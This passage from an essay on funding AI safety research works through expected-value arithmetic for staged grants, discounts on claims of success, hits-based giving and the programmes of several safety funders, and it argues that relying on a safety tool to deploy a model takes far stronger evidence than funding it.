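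0.1 × (60 − 9) − 1 = 4.1

The technique is no better than before. The funder gains because nine times out of ten it now loses 1 instead of 10.

Real tests make mistakes. If a share *s* of sound techniques and a share *f* of unsound ones pass, the average gain is

0.1 × *s* × 51 − 0.9 × *f* × 9 − 1

| First test | Sound techniques that pass | Unsound techniques that pass | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
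| Decisive | 100% | 0% | 4.1 |
| Fairly good | 80% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | −0.2 |
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | −2.5 |

The strict test rejects half of the sound techniques but still does better than the lenient one, because unsound techniques outnumber sound ones nine to one and wrongly passing them does more harm. The lenient test would do better for a claim with an even chance of being true, because rejecting a sound technique would then be the worse mistake.

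The Treasury asks officials to calculate a "switching value", the point at which an assumption would have to change for a proposal to stop being worthwhile. The most useful one here is for the probability of success. Funding the project outright breaks even at a probability of about 17%. The break-even point falls to about 2% with the decisive test and 6.6% with the fairly good test. A funder who starts from the 5% success rate for promising medical discoveries should pay for the decisive test but not the fairly good one. A funder who starts from 20% should be willing to pay for either.

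The first test should address the most likely reason the technique would fail. For a tool meant to find hidden flaws, the test would be to search for planted flaws in competition with a team that can only talk to the model. The funder and the tool's developers should agree in advance what counts as a pass. A progress report halfway through is a poor substitute for this test, since most of the cost growth in American weapons programmes appeared after the main design review.

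GiveWell's deworming grants in India show what happens when a funder doesn't plan its measurements early. Government figures indicated that coverage rose from about 55% to 80% in the three years after the charity began helping. If those figures were right, the grants were about 25 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark. But GiveWell had not paid for surveys before the work began, and independent surveys later gave different results from the government's. GiveWell allowed for progress that would probably have happened anyway, and its best guess was 8 times the benchmark, with a plausible range from 2 to 16. It now prioritizes collecting baseline data.

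GiveWell also records forecasts with its grants. For the 2025 deworming grant, it gave a 70% chance that surveys in two Nigerian states would still find at least 10% of people infected in most affected areas. If funders of safety research did this for every grant and published the results, they would eventually have the base rates that nobody has now.

Staged funding has drawbacks. A good researcher may not leave a secure job for a three-month grant, and a team that knows the test may concentrate on passing it. Applicants also waste effort if they prepare for a second stage that never comes. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) acknowledges this problem in competitions for funding between local authorities. It recommends giving winning bidders a provisional award based on an outline, and making it final only after they have worked out the costs in detail.

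### The case against heavy discounts

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has long defended *hits-based giving*. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in 2016 that a philanthropist can reasonably fund many projects that will probably fail, because a few enormous successes can make up for all the failures. One of his examples was the research behind the contraceptive pill, which the heiress Katharine McCormick largely funded.

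This is compatible with discounting but puts more weight on the size of the payoff. At a 10% chance of success, a project that costs 10 is worth funding outright only if success would return more than 100. The claimed payoff is also an estimate, and often the least reliable one in the proposal. If a funder picks the project with the largest claimed payoff, the optimizer's curse applies to that estimate too.

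A better argument for hits-based giving is that the shrinkage formula can undervalue real breakthroughs. In the earlier example, with a prior mean and variance of 1, only about one technique in 30,000 would be worth 5, so the formula attributes almost any claim of 5 to error. Suppose instead that one technique in 100 is a breakthrough worth 5 and the rest follow the bell curve. The same weakly supported claim then has about a 5% chance of being a breakthrough. The best estimate of its value rises only from 1.8 to about 2.0, but a 5% chance of a breakthrough may well justify a cheap test.

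Discounts can also be self-fulfilling in a neglected field. Only 27 of the 101 promising medical discoveries reached a randomised trial, and some of the other 74 may have failed only because nobody funded a trial. If funders refuse money because the historical success rate is low, and their refusals keep it low, the rate reflects their own behaviour as well as the quality of the ideas. This argument has limits, since most of the discoveries with a favourable trial still did not win a licence.

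Expecting very powerful AI within a few years is a good reason to fund strong candidates quickly, but it doesn't justify funding weak ones in full before testing them. Suppose the delay from the decisive test cuts the eventual return from 60 to 45. For the project with a 10% chance, testing first still gains 2.6 on average, while funding it outright loses 4. For a project with a 50% chance, testing first gains 17 and funding it outright gains 20, so the funder should skip the test.

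The most serious objection to discounting claims of maturity is that it could end slow research. The proof-checking methods that helped Claude write its software proofs in 2026 took people decades to develop. A funder who demanded a widely used product every two years would have stopped that work long before it proved useful. The British Treasury has run into the same difficulty. Its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists "ineffectiveness at assessing transformational change" among the problems it is trying to fix. In its 2026 guidance, the Treasury also tells officials not to reject a proposal simply because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a threshold.

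Funders can protect slow work by setting milestones that suit it. A basic research project might have to answer a question by a certain date, such as whether an SAE's errors keep shrinking as it grows, rather than deliver a tool. A clear "no" would count as a success for the researchers and would still give the funder a reason to stop funding the work. Funders can also reserve part of the budget for such work, so that it doesn't compete with a misuse probe that is nearly ready.

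### How funders of safety research handle the risk

When Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical AI safety research in early 2025, it expected to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which made it easy to apply, but a description that short can't show whether a technique works. The funder's strategy was mixed. It sought both benchmarks for interpretability, which could give the field better tests, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, which are a clear case of hits-based giving.

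The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million and access to computing power. Small grants limit what the institute can lose on any one idea. The institute also has staff who test leading models, so it is better placed than most funders to check a grantee's technique itself. Such a check would be more useful than a milestone report, which grantees usually write about their own work.

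ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, went further towards staged funding. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to provide mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. For the machine learning part, ARIA planned to give several teams small grants to develop proposals and then award £18 million to one of them. This resembles the example in which the funder spends 1 before deciding on the other 9, except that the first stage mostly tests a team's plan. A technique can fail even when the plan is excellent, so such a stage is probably closer to the table's "lenient" row than to its "decisive" row.

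The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes several other ways to pay for interpretability, which divide the risk differently. A grant or tax credit pays for effort, so the government bears the loss if the research fails. A prize pays only for success, as does an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard if anyone develops it. With these two, the government hardly needs to discount the researchers' claims, because it pays nothing until they prove them.

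But prizes need a trustworthy test, and interpretability often lacks one. If the US government had offered a prize in 2016 for the most convincing picture of an image classifier's reasoning, a method that mostly traced the outlines of objects might have won. In its memo, the federation suggests developing standard measures of interpretability but concedes that this may be premature. Those measures should probably come before large prizes. Prizes also suit teams that can afford to work for years without income, which could exclude small academic groups.

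The federation also proposes that government agencies and AI companies attack systems meant for high-stakes use, then apply interpretability tools to the weaknesses they find. This would test the tools on real problems that their inventors did not choose. The test would be even more informative if another team tried to fix the same weaknesses without interpretability.

The memo uses its own evidence less carefully. It says AI companies expect it to take 5–10 years before people can reliably understand the inside of a model, but the source it cites is Amodei's personal bet. It also argues that the potential reward justifies the investment even though the research may fail. Even if that's true, the same argument would support almost any ambitious safety project, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to give this one.

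### Funding a technique and relying on it

The federation also wants agencies to prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes uses. Funding a bad tool wastes grant money, but relying on one to choose a system may lead an agency to deploy something dangerous because the tool found nothing wrong with it.

The required probability can therefore be far higher. Suppose that relying on a sound technique brings a benefit of 1 and relying on an unsound one causes a loss of 99. Relying on it is worthwhile only if

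*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 99

so *p*, the probability that the technique is sound, must be above 99%. In the earlier example, a probability of 17% was enough to fund the whole project without a test. A technique with a 60% chance of being sound could be an excellent grant and a terrible basis for releasing a model.

A funder choosing between equally well-tested proposals can often ignore the discount, because shrinking every claim by the same weight towards the same average leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone relying on a tool needs to know how well it actually works, even if it is the best one available. If a developer believes that a monitor catches 99% of attacks but it really catches 95%, five times as many attacks get through as the developer planned for.

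A technique that serves as one safeguard among several needs less proof than one that people rely on alone. But people may gradually remove the other safeguards because the new one seems to work. They would then be relying on it and would need much stronger evidence than they had when they installed it.

A grant is usually a single decision, but a developer has to decide again whether to rely on a tool each time it replaces the model. Earlier tests still count, but less than before. In the shrinkage example, a claim of 5 with an error variance of 0.25 gave an estimate of 4.2. If changing the model raises the error variance to 1, the estimate drops to 3.0 until someone tests the tool again.
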